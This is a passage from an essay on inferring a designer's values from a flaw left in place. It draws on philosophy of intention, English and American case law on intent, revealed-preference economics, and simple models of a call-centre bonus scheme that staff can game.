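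The tests are harder to apply to a flaw that a designer leaves in place. Terror Bomber has to fly a plane, but a manager who wants calls to go unsolved can do nothing while his staff leave them unsolved. If everything goes as he hopes, he has nothing to work out or retry, so he looks exactly like a manager who is indifferent. His inaction is informative only when something might prevent the failure, like the free software or the proud staff. The second test is also misleading when the rejected plan was expensive, because a manager may turn down a repair to save money rather than to preserve the flaw. And a plan that takes the failure into account does not always show that the manager intends it. If he hires extra staff to handle repeat calls, he is preparing for faults he expects to remain unsolved.

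Even where the tests work, they only distinguish a manager who wants the failure from one who is indifferent or reluctant. Indifferent and reluctant managers would both accept the software and leave honest staff alone. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether a manager ever gave anything up for the customers' sake.

One objection to the claim that Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the children's deaths is that he considered the whole package, including those deaths, and decided in favour of it, so perhaps he intends all of it. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* discusses how philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that people decide on whole packages. Rozeboom objects that a decision is supposed to be the conclusion of one's deliberation, and good deliberation takes the bad parts into account. Bratman accepts that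 people decide on whole packages but denies that they intend everything in them. His view fits what Leibniz said of God, whose final will chooses a world with sin in it even though he is against the sin. It also fits how people plan, since someone who chooses a job with a long commute doesn't then try to keep the commute long.

Di Nucci points to another of Bratman's remarks, which limits what the tests can show about anyone's values. Bratman says that the two pilots need not differ in their inclination to bomb the school if that were the only bombing available. They may only have had different options. So Strategic Bomber's lack of an intention to kill the children is a fact about his plan, and he might have adopted Terror Bomber's plan if there had been no munitions plant. Similarly, a manager who gets short queues without needing any customer to suffer may be a decent person, or may never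 have faced a situation in which short queues required it.

### Double effect and results that are too close

The doctrine of double effect turns the difference between intending and foreseeing into a moral rule. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers expanded this into four conditions for doing something that has both a good and a bad effect:

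1. The act must be good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person must not will the bad effect, and should avoid it if the good effect can be had without it.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.
4. The good effect must be important enough to make up for the bad one.

The doctrine covers when an act is permissible, not what the act shows about the person, but part of the second condition is useful as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who regret causing a harm will tend to avoid it or keep it small. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must accept some extra risk to reduce them. By the same reasoning, a manager who regrets the unsolved calls but can't afford to change the pay scheme should at least ring back a few customers each week.

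The entry also gives a good example of a harm that is unintended but still damning. A doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to stop the pain, with the death as a side effect. But no doctor who gave normal weight to the patient's life would accept the death to relieve that pain.

Applying the doctrine requires a line between means and side effects, and people can redraw that line to suit themselves. Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, imagined a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. If they used dynamite to clear the way, could they claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect? Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about Terror Bomber, who strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.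 FitzPatrick (2006) reports in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that Bennett and others concluded that people apply the distinction too arbitrarily for it to have the moral importance they give it.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to repair the doctrine by asking whether the agent intends to affect or involve the victims for his own purposes, in a way that he can see will harm them. He need not intend the harm itself. The cave explorers fail this test because they mean to do something to the fat man and what they do kills him. Quinn thought such choices were harder to justify because they treat the victim as available for use.

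The problem arises for designers too. Critics suspected HMRC of letting its telephone service decay to push taxpayers online. If they were right, an official might have said that HMRC wanted people to use the website and that the hours they lost on the phone were a side effect. That would be a poor excuse, since the waiting drives callers to the website. On Quinn's version, the excuse fails immediately because the plan works by doing something to the callers.

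Closeness is less of an obstacle for someone trying to work out a designer's values than it is for moralists. We can ask whether the official would have switched to an equally cheap way of moving people online that wasted nobody's time, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the lost hours were a means or a side effect. It's better not to rely on that label, since Joshua Knobe and others have found that people more readily call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it.

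### Virtual certainty in English murder law

Courts must distinguish foreseeing a result from intending it, because a prison sentence may depend on the difference. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and for about 25 years the country's highest court repeatedly considered how much foresight was enough to meet that requirement.

In 1972 Pearl Hyam poured petrol through the letterbox of her former lover's new partner and set it alight. Two of the woman's children died. Hyam said she had meant only to frighten the woman into leaving. The trial judge told the jury they could convict her of murder if she knew death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords upheld the conviction in *Hyam v DPP* by three votes to two.

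If the family had escaped and moved away, Hyam's plan would have succeeded completely, so by Bratman's tests she probably did not intend the deaths. But before starting the fire, she checked that the man was at his own home. This suggests that she understood the danger to anyone in the house she set on fire and made sure to protect the one person she cared about. The check is stronger evidence of how much the children mattered to her than her knowledge of the odds is.

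The Lords retreated from *Hyam* in *R v Moloney* (1985). Moloney, a soldier on leave, had been drinking with his stepfather and shot him dead while they competed to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge held that foresight of a probable result is evidence of intention but not the same as intention. He also wrote that a man who boards a plane he knows to be bound for Manchester clearly intends to go there, even if he is only running from pursuers and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. This is doubtful by Bratman's tests, because if the plane landed in Leeds instead, the fugitive would have no reason to look for a train to Manchester.

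A year later, in *R v Hancock and Shankland*, Lord Scarman reasoned that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the person foresaw it, and that if they foresaw it, the probability that they intended it is greater. The first step is sensible, but the second is only partly sound. People who aim at a result tend to choose acts that are likely to produce it, and people who strongly want to avoid a result tend to refuse such acts. Going ahead when harm is nearly certain is therefore evidence against the person having cared a great deal about avoiding it. But the person may have wanted the harm or merely given it no weight, and high probability alone does little to show which.

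The present rule comes from *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit something hard and died of a fractured skull. The trial judge had asked the jury whether Woollin realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the Lords thought this too low a standard for murder. Where a jury needs guidance on intention, the judge should tell jurors that they may not find it unless death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant knew this.

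Under *Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he knew was virtually certain, but lawyers still disagree about whether it must. The wording only bars a jury from finding intention without that knowledge. The Court of Appeal later treated the rule as one about evidence, though it saw little practical difference. If the rule concerns evidence, it resembles the onlooker's inference about the manager. If it is a definition, English murder law has adopted a limited form of Sidgwick's view, covering results foreseen as virtually certain but not those foreseen as probable.

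### Purpose, knowledge and "in spite of"

American lawyers can avoid this quarrel by using a separate word for each state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, separates *purpose* from *knowledge*. A person causes a result purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. *Recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, ranks below both.

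Under the Model Penal Code, a killing is murder if it is done purposely or knowingly, so a prosecutor need not show that the killer wanted anyone dead. But helping with someone else's crime generally requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. A reckless killing is also murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Someone who fires into an occupied house for fun may hope that nobody gets hurt, but if he kills someone, a prosecutor can use his conduct to prove extreme indifference without claiming that he wanted to kill.

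A designer might take care not to find out about a flaw, so as not to count as knowing about it. The Code partly prevents this. When a crime requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believed that it didn't. The manager could not claim ignorance that his staff were hanging up on people if he strongly suspected it and told the supervisor to stop sending reports.

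*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) is the leading American case on the motives of legislatures. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime preference in civil-service hiring, ranking every veteran who passed an exam above every non-veteran. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on an exam for one post but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. She argued that the legislature must have intended to keep women out of the better jobs, since anyone could foresee that the law would do so.

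The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislature must have chosen its policy at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court accepted that harm this inevitable supports a strong inference that the legislators wanted it, but said that "an inference is a working tool, not a synonym for proof." It reasoned that the legitimate aim of rewarding veterans was enough to explain the law, which also disadvantaged many men who had never served.

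Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that the legislature could have added some points to veterans' scores or limited the preference to a few years after discharge, which would have helped veterans while harming women much less. He also noted that until 1971 the state had exempted jobs "especially calling for women", which in practice were mostly low-grade clerical jobs. In his view, the state should have had to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

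Marshall's point about alternatives is good evidence that the legislature gave little weight to women's careers, but weaker evidence that it wanted to hurt them. Legislators who never thought about women's careers would also have ignored the milder schemes. The phrase "in spite of" suggests a reluctant decision, yet legislators who were indifferent to the effect pass the Court's test as well as those who regretted it. The call-centre manager would probably pass too, unless someone could show that he chose the pay scheme partly because it left faults unsolved.

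### Suppliers who knew about misuse

Two recent cases concern businesses that knew some customers would misuse what they sold. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Mexican government's suit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, so Mexico had to argue that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. It alleged that they knowingly supplied rogue dealers, refused to police their distribution, and designed guns to appeal to cartels, including a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

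The Court unanimously ruled against Mexico without a trial, holding that the complaint would not establish aiding and abetting even if its plausible allegations were true. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Court had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But an accomplice must take part in a crime as something he "wishes to bring about". Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted, and the companies were two levels above the shops, selling to independent distributors. Mexico had plausibly alleged only indifference. The companies' failure to control dealers was an omission, and omissions rarely make anyone an accomplice without a separate duty to act.

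To show what would have been enough, Kagan described *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), about a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor received 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. By Mexico's own account, the gun makers treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones.

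The Court took special treatment as proof, much as Anscombe did when she said that the man at the pump must do nothing outside his usual job to help the poisoning. Looking for special treatment is sensible because a seller who is indifferent to crime has no reason to treat criminal customers differently, except that they may buy more. A seller who cultivates them therefore probably wants their crimes to continue, at least as a source of income. The absence of special treatment is much less informative about whether the seller cared, because we would expect equal terms for everyone both from an indifferent company and from one that dislikes the crimes but finds prevention too expensive.

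The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) had more specific evidence. Cox supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share songs illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Some employees wrote that they did not want to lose subscribers' payments by acting on the notices. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

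All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough. Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution could make a provider liable.

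Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this rule too narrow. She argued that knowledge can sometimes establish intent, as when someone hands over a gun certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. But she thought Cox did not know enough to show intent. A notice identified a connection, not a person, so the culprit might be anyone in a household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served university housing, hospitals or whole regional internet companies. She concluded that the plaintiffs had shown at most that Cox was "indifferent".

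Sotomayor's distinction is close to the one between specific and general foresight, though hers depends on who will do wrong as well as on what will happen. The culprit's identity seems less important for inferring Cox's values than she makes it. Cox could be nearly sure that a certain connection would carry more pirated music without knowing which family member was responsible. Not knowing does give Cox more reason to leave the connection on, since cutting it would also punish innocent people and, in a hospital, could do serious harm.

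The 32 terminations for infringement are weak evidence that Cox wanted its customers to infringe. Cutting off someone who doesn't pay costs a company almost nothing, while cutting off a paying infringer loses it revenue. Cox's greater readiness to cut off nonpayers therefore suggests that it gave the music companies' rights less weight than its own revenue, which is different from wanting infringement. Cox also said that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. If that is right, it did a good deal to stop infringement, but it may have done so out of legal caution. Federal law protected internet providers from liability if they had a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, so even an indifferent company had a motive to send warnings.

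### What else a legal standard has to do

Legal tests would be poor guides to motive even if judges applied them perfectly, because courts choose them partly for other reasons. A murder conviction in England carries a mandatory life sentence, and people generally think it is worse to impose that sentence on someone who deserved less than to convict a murderer only of manslaughter. A high threshold such as virtual certainty makes sense for that reason alone. The virtual certainty test can also be too broad. If foreseeing a death as certain always meant intending it, a doctor who gave a dying patient proper pain relief, believing it would shorten the patient's life, would be a murderer. At the trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor may relieve pain even if the treatment incidentally shortens life.

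Some legal rules about intent are open fictions. Sotomayor quotes a standard American summary of the law of civil wrongs, under which a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain "is treated by the law as if he had in fact desired" it. This may be a fair rule for deciding who pays for an injury, but a verdict under it is not a finding about desire. Nor are the rulings for Cox and the gun manufacturers findings that the companies cared about the victims. Kagan and Sotomayor both used the word "indifferent" to describe what the plaintiffs had shown.

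Courts also have to consider how a rule will affect future conduct. Kagan noted that Congress had passed the gun statute to stop suits like Mexico's, and that Mexico's theory would have allowed most of them to proceed. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule in *Cox* destroys the incentive Congress had created for internet providers to act against piracy, since a provider that does nothing now faces no realistic risk of liability. She observed that Cox is free to abandon its policy of responding to notices. Cox's future conduct should be better evidence of what it values than anything the jury saw, because fear of this kind of lawsuit will no longer explain a decision to keep warning and suspending paying customers.

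## How much a single choice can reveal about values

Courts decide whether someone's state of mind crosses a legal threshold. Economists who study choices usually want to know how much a person values one thing in terms of another, which is closer to what an onlooker wants to know about the call-centre manager. If we knew what fixing the pay scheme would have cost him, we could put an upper limit on how much he valued a solved call. We could also estimate how likely he is to be indifferent to the failure or to want it.

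### Choices, beliefs and options

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory now called *revealed preference* in 1938. Economists at the time explained what people bought by the "utility" they got from it, which nobody knew how to measure. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how Samuelson tried to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same money, she has revealed a preference for tea.

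The theory requires people to choose consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a rule called the weak axiom, under which someone who chooses tea when coffee is available must not choose coffee on another occasion when both are available. Economists later proved that if a person's choices are consistent enough, one can construct a scale of numerical values that would produce them. Beck points out that this programme was meant to get rid of utility but ended up supplying the tools for calculating it.

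The economist Amartya Sen was an early critic, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of his objections, which he developed later, is that the other available options can change what a choice means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the apple is the only fruit in the bowl, she politely takes nothing. If there is also an orange, she takes the apple. Her choices break the rules of consistent choice, although there is nothing odd about her tastes. Similarly, the manager might keep his pay scheme when the only alternative is to record his staff's calls, because recording would look like an accusation. If head office had also proposed dismissals, recording would look lenient and he might accept it.

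The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will be wrong about what she does next. Likewise, a manager who ignores the supervisor's warning may not care, or may care but not believe it. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear.

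Some economists reply that by "preference" they mean only a pattern in someone's choices. This makes some sense for an organisation, which has no single mind. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, studied how a state highways division chose routes for freeways and worked out a rule that matched its choices. But on this definition, saying that the manager preferred his scheme to the repair only repeats that he kept the scheme. The onlookers want to know why he kept it and what he would do in other circumstances.

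A pattern of choices can also mislead us about what someone would choose in other circumstances. Beck discusses a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. If we watched her only on days without meetings, we would conclude that she always prefers coffee. A manager we watch only during the December rush may seem to care about nothing but short queues.

Observing more behaviour won't necessarily reveal what someone believes. Beck notes that we can derive people's beliefs from their behaviour only if we already know their preferences, so we need separate evidence of one or the other. (Researchers who build machines to learn people's goals from their behaviour have proved general versions of this problem.) For the manager, that evidence might be a reply to the supervisor's email, or a budget that sets money aside for repeat calls.

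### An upper limit on the weight

Suppose we do know what the manager believed. Let *c* be the cost of preventing the failure, *p* the probability he gives to the failure if he does nothing, and *D* the damage it would do, measured in unsolved calls. Let *w* be the value, in pounds, that he places on a solved call.

If he does nothing, he expects to lose *pD* solved calls, which are worth *wpD* pounds to him. If he prevents the failure, he loses *c* pounds. A manager who compares the two and does nothing must think that prevention costs at least as much as it is worth, so

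*wpD* ≤ *c*, and therefore *w* ≤ *c*/(*pD*).

Suppose the designer does not prevent a failure that he thinks is 90% likely and that would leave 10,000 calls unsolved. If prevention would have cost £45,000, then *w*, the value he places on a solved call, is at most 45,000/(0.9 × 10,000), or £5.

The manager's inaction sets only an upper limit of £5 on the value they place on a solved call. A manager who would pay £4.90 would have done nothing, and so would one who would pay 10p, one who would pay nothing, or one who wants the calls to go unsolved and so gives solving them a negative weight. We also can't judge from this limit whether £5 is too little. That amount might be reasonable if an unsolved call means a second conversation about a wrong bill, but it would be callous if it means an elderly customer has no working telephone for a week.

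The calculation assumes that the manager is rational, that he knows the fix would work, and that *c* includes everything he would have to give up. If he thought the fix had only an even chance of working, the limit would double to £10. The limit would also be £10 if the fix would start a quarrel with his staff that he would pay another £45,000 to avoid. In economic models of bonus schemes, even the best available scheme can leave some room for gaming, so removing the flaw may mean giving up something that doesn't appear in any budget. An onlooker who misses such losses will set the limit too low and may underestimate how much the manager cares. Missing a benefit sets the limit too high. If fixing the scheme would save £20,000 by reducing repeat calls, its net cost is £25,000 and the limit falls to about £2.78.

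The formula illustrates Hausman's objection. Without knowing the manager's beliefs, we can say only that *w* × *p* is at most £4.50. If he thought the failure 90% likely, he values a solved call at no more than £5, but if he thought it 10% likely, he might value one at up to £45. The supervisor's estimate of *p* doesn't help unless the manager held the same one.

Economists have used this kind of limit to study real decisions. In 1987 Congress allowed American states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and forty states did so immediately. Higher speeds save time but cause more deaths. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, reasoned that a state would raise its speed limit only if it valued the time saved per extra death more than preventing that death. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the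 Value of a Statistical Life*, they estimate that the 21 states for which they had complete data saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, so the states valued preventing a death at no more than about that amount. A further model, designed to estimate the value itself, generally gave lower but very imprecise figures.

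Ashenfelter and Greenstone had to assume that legislators knew about the trade-off and that their decisions reflected the wishes of a fairly typical driver. The first assumption is reasonable because a widely circulated 1984 report had summarised the evidence on speed and deaths. For the second, they point out that no state reversed its decision, but this is weaker support because legislatures often leave laws alone for other reasons. The dollar limit also depends on what an hour in a car is worth. If legislators thought drivers valued it at half the average wage, the dollar limit would fall to about $770,000.

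Ashenfelter and Greenstone's results for individual states give reason for caution in applying the method to one designer. The estimated value of the time saved per death ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. They found that sampling error could explain all of this variation, so the estimates don't show that Wisconsin valued lives more than Arkansas did.

### Three managers who did nothing

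The upper limit leaves open whether the manager sincerely wants calls solved, is indifferent, or is malicious. To decide which he is likely to be, we need to know how common each kind of manager is and how often each would do nothing.

Suppose 1,000 managers have all received the supervisor's warning. Of these, 800 are sincere, 180 are indifferent and 20 want the failure. The fix costs only £900, so by the formula above, a manager who knowingly refuses it values a solved call at no more than 10p. Nearly all sincere managers value one at more than that and would pay for the fix unless they overlooked or misunderstood it. Suppose 10% of the sincere managers do nothing, along with 90% of the indifferent ones and all 20 who want the failure. The remaining indifferent managers fix the scheme for some unrelated reason, such as pleasing the supervisor.

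That leaves 262 managers who did nothing, of whom 80 are sincere, 162 indifferent and 20 malicious. If all we know about our manager is that he did nothing, the chance that he is sincere is 80/262, or about 31%. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Now suppose the fix costs £45,000. Many sincere managers would rather spend that money on something else, so assume 80% of them do nothing, as do 95% of the indifferent managers and all the malicious ones. The table shows both results.

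| | Sincere | Indifferent | Wants the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers at the start | 800 | 180 | 20 |
| Do nothing when the fix is cheap | 80 | 162 | 20 |
| Share of those who do nothing | 31% | 62% | 8% |
| Do nothing when the fix is costly | 640 | 171 | 20 |
| Share of those who do nothing | 77% | 21% | 2% |

(The shares for the cheap fix add up to 101% because of rounding.)

When the fix is costly, the manager's inaction is very weak evidence that he is indifferent, lowering the chance that he is sincere only from 80% to 77%. When the fix is cheap, inaction is strong evidence, because an indifferent manager is nine times as likely as a sincere one to do nothing.

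Inaction is much weaker evidence of malice, even when the fix is cheap. It raises the chance that the manager wants the failure from 2% to 8%, but only because it makes sincerity much less likely. A malicious manager is only about 1.1 times as likely as an indifferent one to do nothing, so inaction barely helps us to tell them apart. Even if we could rule out sincerity, the chance of malice would be only 11%. To make malice the more likely explanation, we would need to see something an indifferent manager would rarely do, such as cancelling a repair that someone else had already paid for.

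This resembles Hanlon's razor, "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) ask whether this is good advice and critically examine two arguments for it. The example supports a similar rule about indifference, but only because malice was rare to begin with and indifference explains inaction almost as well as malice does.

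The starting numbers are invented. A more suspicious onlooker might assume that only half of managers are sincere, 40% are indifferent and 10% want the failure. A manager who refused the cheap fix would then have about a 10% chance of being sincere, a 71% chance of being indifferent and a 20% chance of wanting the failure. The two onlookers would disagree about the manager, but if they accept the same likelihood ratios, they agree about how strongly his inaction counts as evidence. Settling a dispute about the starting numbers requires evidence about managers in general or about this manager's past.

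### What sharpens the estimate

A single refusal sets only an upper limit on how much the manager values an extra solved call, but a series of choices at different prices can also set a lower limit. Suppose that over three years he approves every proposal that costs less than £3 for each extra solved call and rejects every proposal that costs more than £4. Then he probably values an extra solved call at between £3 and £4, and he is neither indifferent nor malicious.

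Repeated inaction can reveal more than a single refusal. If the manager turns down a second cheap fix, and his reasons for the two refusals are independent, the chance that he is sincere falls from 31% to about 5%. But the reasons are often not independent. If he never reads the supervisor's reports, twelve months of inaction have a single cause and provide little more evidence than one month.

In *What Do Policies Value?* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight developed a way to infer a government's values from many choices at once. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households to decide who would get help. Ranking one household above another suggests that helping the first was worth more by the programme's own standards, which could be because that household would benefit more or because the government cared more about it. A government that puts the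 poor first may therefore favour the poor, weigh everyone equally if the poor gain more, or even favour the rich if the poor gain much more.

They therefore estimated how much different households gained and calculated which weights best fitted the ranking. Indigenous households were more likely to get help, but they also gained so much more from it that, if anything, the ranking fits a government that gave them less weight than other households. Reading their higher chance of getting help as favouritism would therefore be a mistake, and a similar one is easy to make about the manager. If he follows up unsolved calls from businesses and ignores those from pensioners, he may prefer businesses, or the businesses' faults may be easier to solve on a second attempt.

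Even with many choices to study, economists rarely find an exact value without strong assumptions. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) warns that inferring values from choices has limited use even when people care only about themselves, and that learning how much they care about what happens to others is harder still. An onlooker faces this second problem with the manager.

A fall in the cost of prevention is a particularly useful test. Suppose the manager refuses the £45,000 fix and says it is too expensive. Based on the numbers in the table, there is a 77% chance that he is sincere. A year later, new software does the same job for £900, and he still does nothing. The chance that he is sincere falls to about 27%, and the chance that he is indifferent rises to about 65%. His original excuse may have been honest, but it no longer explains his inaction. The test works only if he knows about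 the software.

The manager's other spending on the same goal sets a lower limit on how much he values a solved call. If he pays £8,000 for training that he expects to solve another 2,000 calls, he values a solved call at £4 or more. His refusal of the £45,000 fix sets the upper limit at £5. The lower limit holds only if he bought the training to solve calls. If the training also made staff faster, he might have bought it for that reason.

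Sometimes the two limits contradict each other. Suppose the manager spends £20 per solved call on training but refuses to spend £5 per solved call on fixing the pay scheme. No single weight fits both decisions, so at least one of our assumptions must be wrong. He might doubt that the fix would work, or changing the pay scheme might have a cost we missed. We should look for explanations like these before we conclude that he doesn't care.

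Concealment is also evidence, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose that the manager not only refuses the cheap fix but also deletes the figures on repeat calls before head office can see them. He probably knew about the failure and expected someone to object. A manager with a good reason for keeping the scheme would more often give that reason. Say that, among managers who refused the fix, 5% of the sincere ones would delete the figures, perhaps out of embarrassment, compared with 20% of the indifferent ones and 60% of the malicious ones. The chance that he is sincere then falls from 31% to 8%, and the chance that he wants the failure rises from 8% to 25%. Indifference is still the most likely explanation, at 67%, because an indifferent manager may also hide a failure to keep his job.

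### What blurs it

The calculation for the cheap fix depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of sincere managers would overlook it. If half of them would, the chance that a manager who does nothing is sincere rises from 31% to 69%. Research on pensions suggests that people often leave things as they are without really deciding to. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) discusses four American companies that changed how workers joined their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of workers were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The workers' views about saving are unlikely to have differed that much, and many evidently accepted whatever happened if they did nothing.

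An onlooker can learn more from a decision someone had to make than from one they could avoid. In lecture slides on the same subject, Laibson (2010) gives participation rates of 50% when workers could join by ticking a box, 70% when they had to choose whether to join, and 90% when their employer enrolled them by default. The 70% seems the best guide to what workers wanted, though the form may have influenced them too. If head office makes the manager sign a statement each year that he has reviewed the pay scheme and wants to keep it, we learn more from his signature than from another year of silence.

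Inertia can affect people even when they are actively making proposals. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, calculated how much weight each party's tax plans gave to people with different incomes. All the parties gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and their weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system. It seems more likely that the parties started from that system and changed what they could than that they all agreed with it. Similarly, a manager who slightly adjusts a bad pay scheme he inherited may reveal more about his predecessor's values than about his own.

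A manager may also intend to fix the scheme but keep putting it off out of weakness of will. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives anything in the future half the weight of anything in the present. If an investment costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, she will plan to make it next month, because the cost and benefit are both in the future and count as 2 and 3. When next month comes, the cost counts as 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so she puts it off.

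Suppose the manager is like this and values a solved call at £7. The £45,000 fix would save an expected 9,000 calls, worth £63,000 to him. A month ahead, he thinks the fix is worth making. On the day, he would have to pay the full £45,000 for a future benefit that feels worth only £31,500, so he waits another month. Using our formula, we would wrongly conclude that he values a solved call at no more than £5. For someone who discounts the future this heavily, the correct upper limit is £10. Repeated postponements, each with a sincere new date, would be a sign of such discounting, although an indifferent manager can also promise to act next month.

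The manager may also doubt that the fix would work. If he thinks it has a probability *q* of preventing a failure that would otherwise happen, the limit becomes *c*/(*qpD*). If he gives it a one in ten chance of success, refusing the £45,000 fix shows only that he values a solved call at no more than £50. Refusing a complicated fix reveals even less about his values, because, as Beshears and colleagues note, people put off hard decisions when working out what to do takes effort. But doubt is a better excuse for refusing an expensive repair than for refusing to find out whether it works. If a £500 trial on one team could show whether the new pay scheme solved the problem, a sincere manager would usually want to know the result.

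## Why a designer who dislikes gaming may still leave room for it

The bonus that tempts the call centre's staff to game the count also encourages them to do real work, so a manager who abolishes it to end the gaming loses some of that work. Economists have modelled this trade-off for decades. In many of their models, an employer who gains nothing from gaming knows it will happen and still chooses a scheme that permits it.

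### A bonus that buys work and gaming together

Suppose an employer pays a worker *s* for each unit of measured output. The worker can raise the measure through real effort, *e*, or through gaming, *g*, such as closing calls without solving them. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2 and gaming costs *g*²/2, in the same units as pay, so each additional unit of either costs more than the last. The employer sees only the total, *e* + *g*. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, and gaming is worth nothing.

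The worker chooses *e* and *g* to make this as large as possible:

*s*(*e* + *g*) − *e*²/2 − *g*²/2.

A little more effort earns *s* per unit and costs *e* per unit, so the worker adds effort until *e* = *s*. The same reasoning gives *g* = *s*, so half of the measured output will be fake whatever rate the employer sets.

The employer has to cover both of the worker's costs, since otherwise the worker would take another job. These costs add up to *s*², so the employer's profit is

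*s* − *s*².

At a rate of 0 the worker makes no effort and does no gaming, so the profit is 0. At a rate of 1 the worker puts in one unit of effort, but covering the costs of effort and gaming uses up the whole benefit. The best rate is 0.5, which gives 0.5 units of effort, 0.5 units of gaming and a profit of 0.25. At that rate the employer pays 0.125 to cover the worker's cost of gaming, an expense it would like to avoid.

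Now suppose an audit would end the gaming. The worker's only cost is then *s*²/2, and the profit of *s* − *s*²/2 is highest at a rate of 1, where it reaches 0.5 before the employer pays for the audit. The audit is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than 0.25. If it costs 0.3, even a sincere employer will not buy it, and the gaming will continue.

Only half of the audit's value comes from the waste it prevents. Ending the gaming while keeping the rate at 0.5 would raise the profit from 0.25 to 0.375. The other half comes from being able to double the rate safely. An onlooker who counts only the waste would think an employer was right to refuse an audit priced at 0.2, even though the audit would have raised the profit by 0.25.

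A sincere employer may tolerate more gaming when gaming is easier. If gaming costs the worker *g*²/6, the worker games three times as much as they work. The employer does best by cutting the rate to 0.25, but gaming still rises to 0.75 and makes up three quarters of measured output.

Boettger and Greer defended employers who reward one thing while hoping for another. They argued that organisations often have two conflicting goals. The employer in this example has only one goal and still ends up with a scheme that staff can game.

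### Work that the measure leaves out

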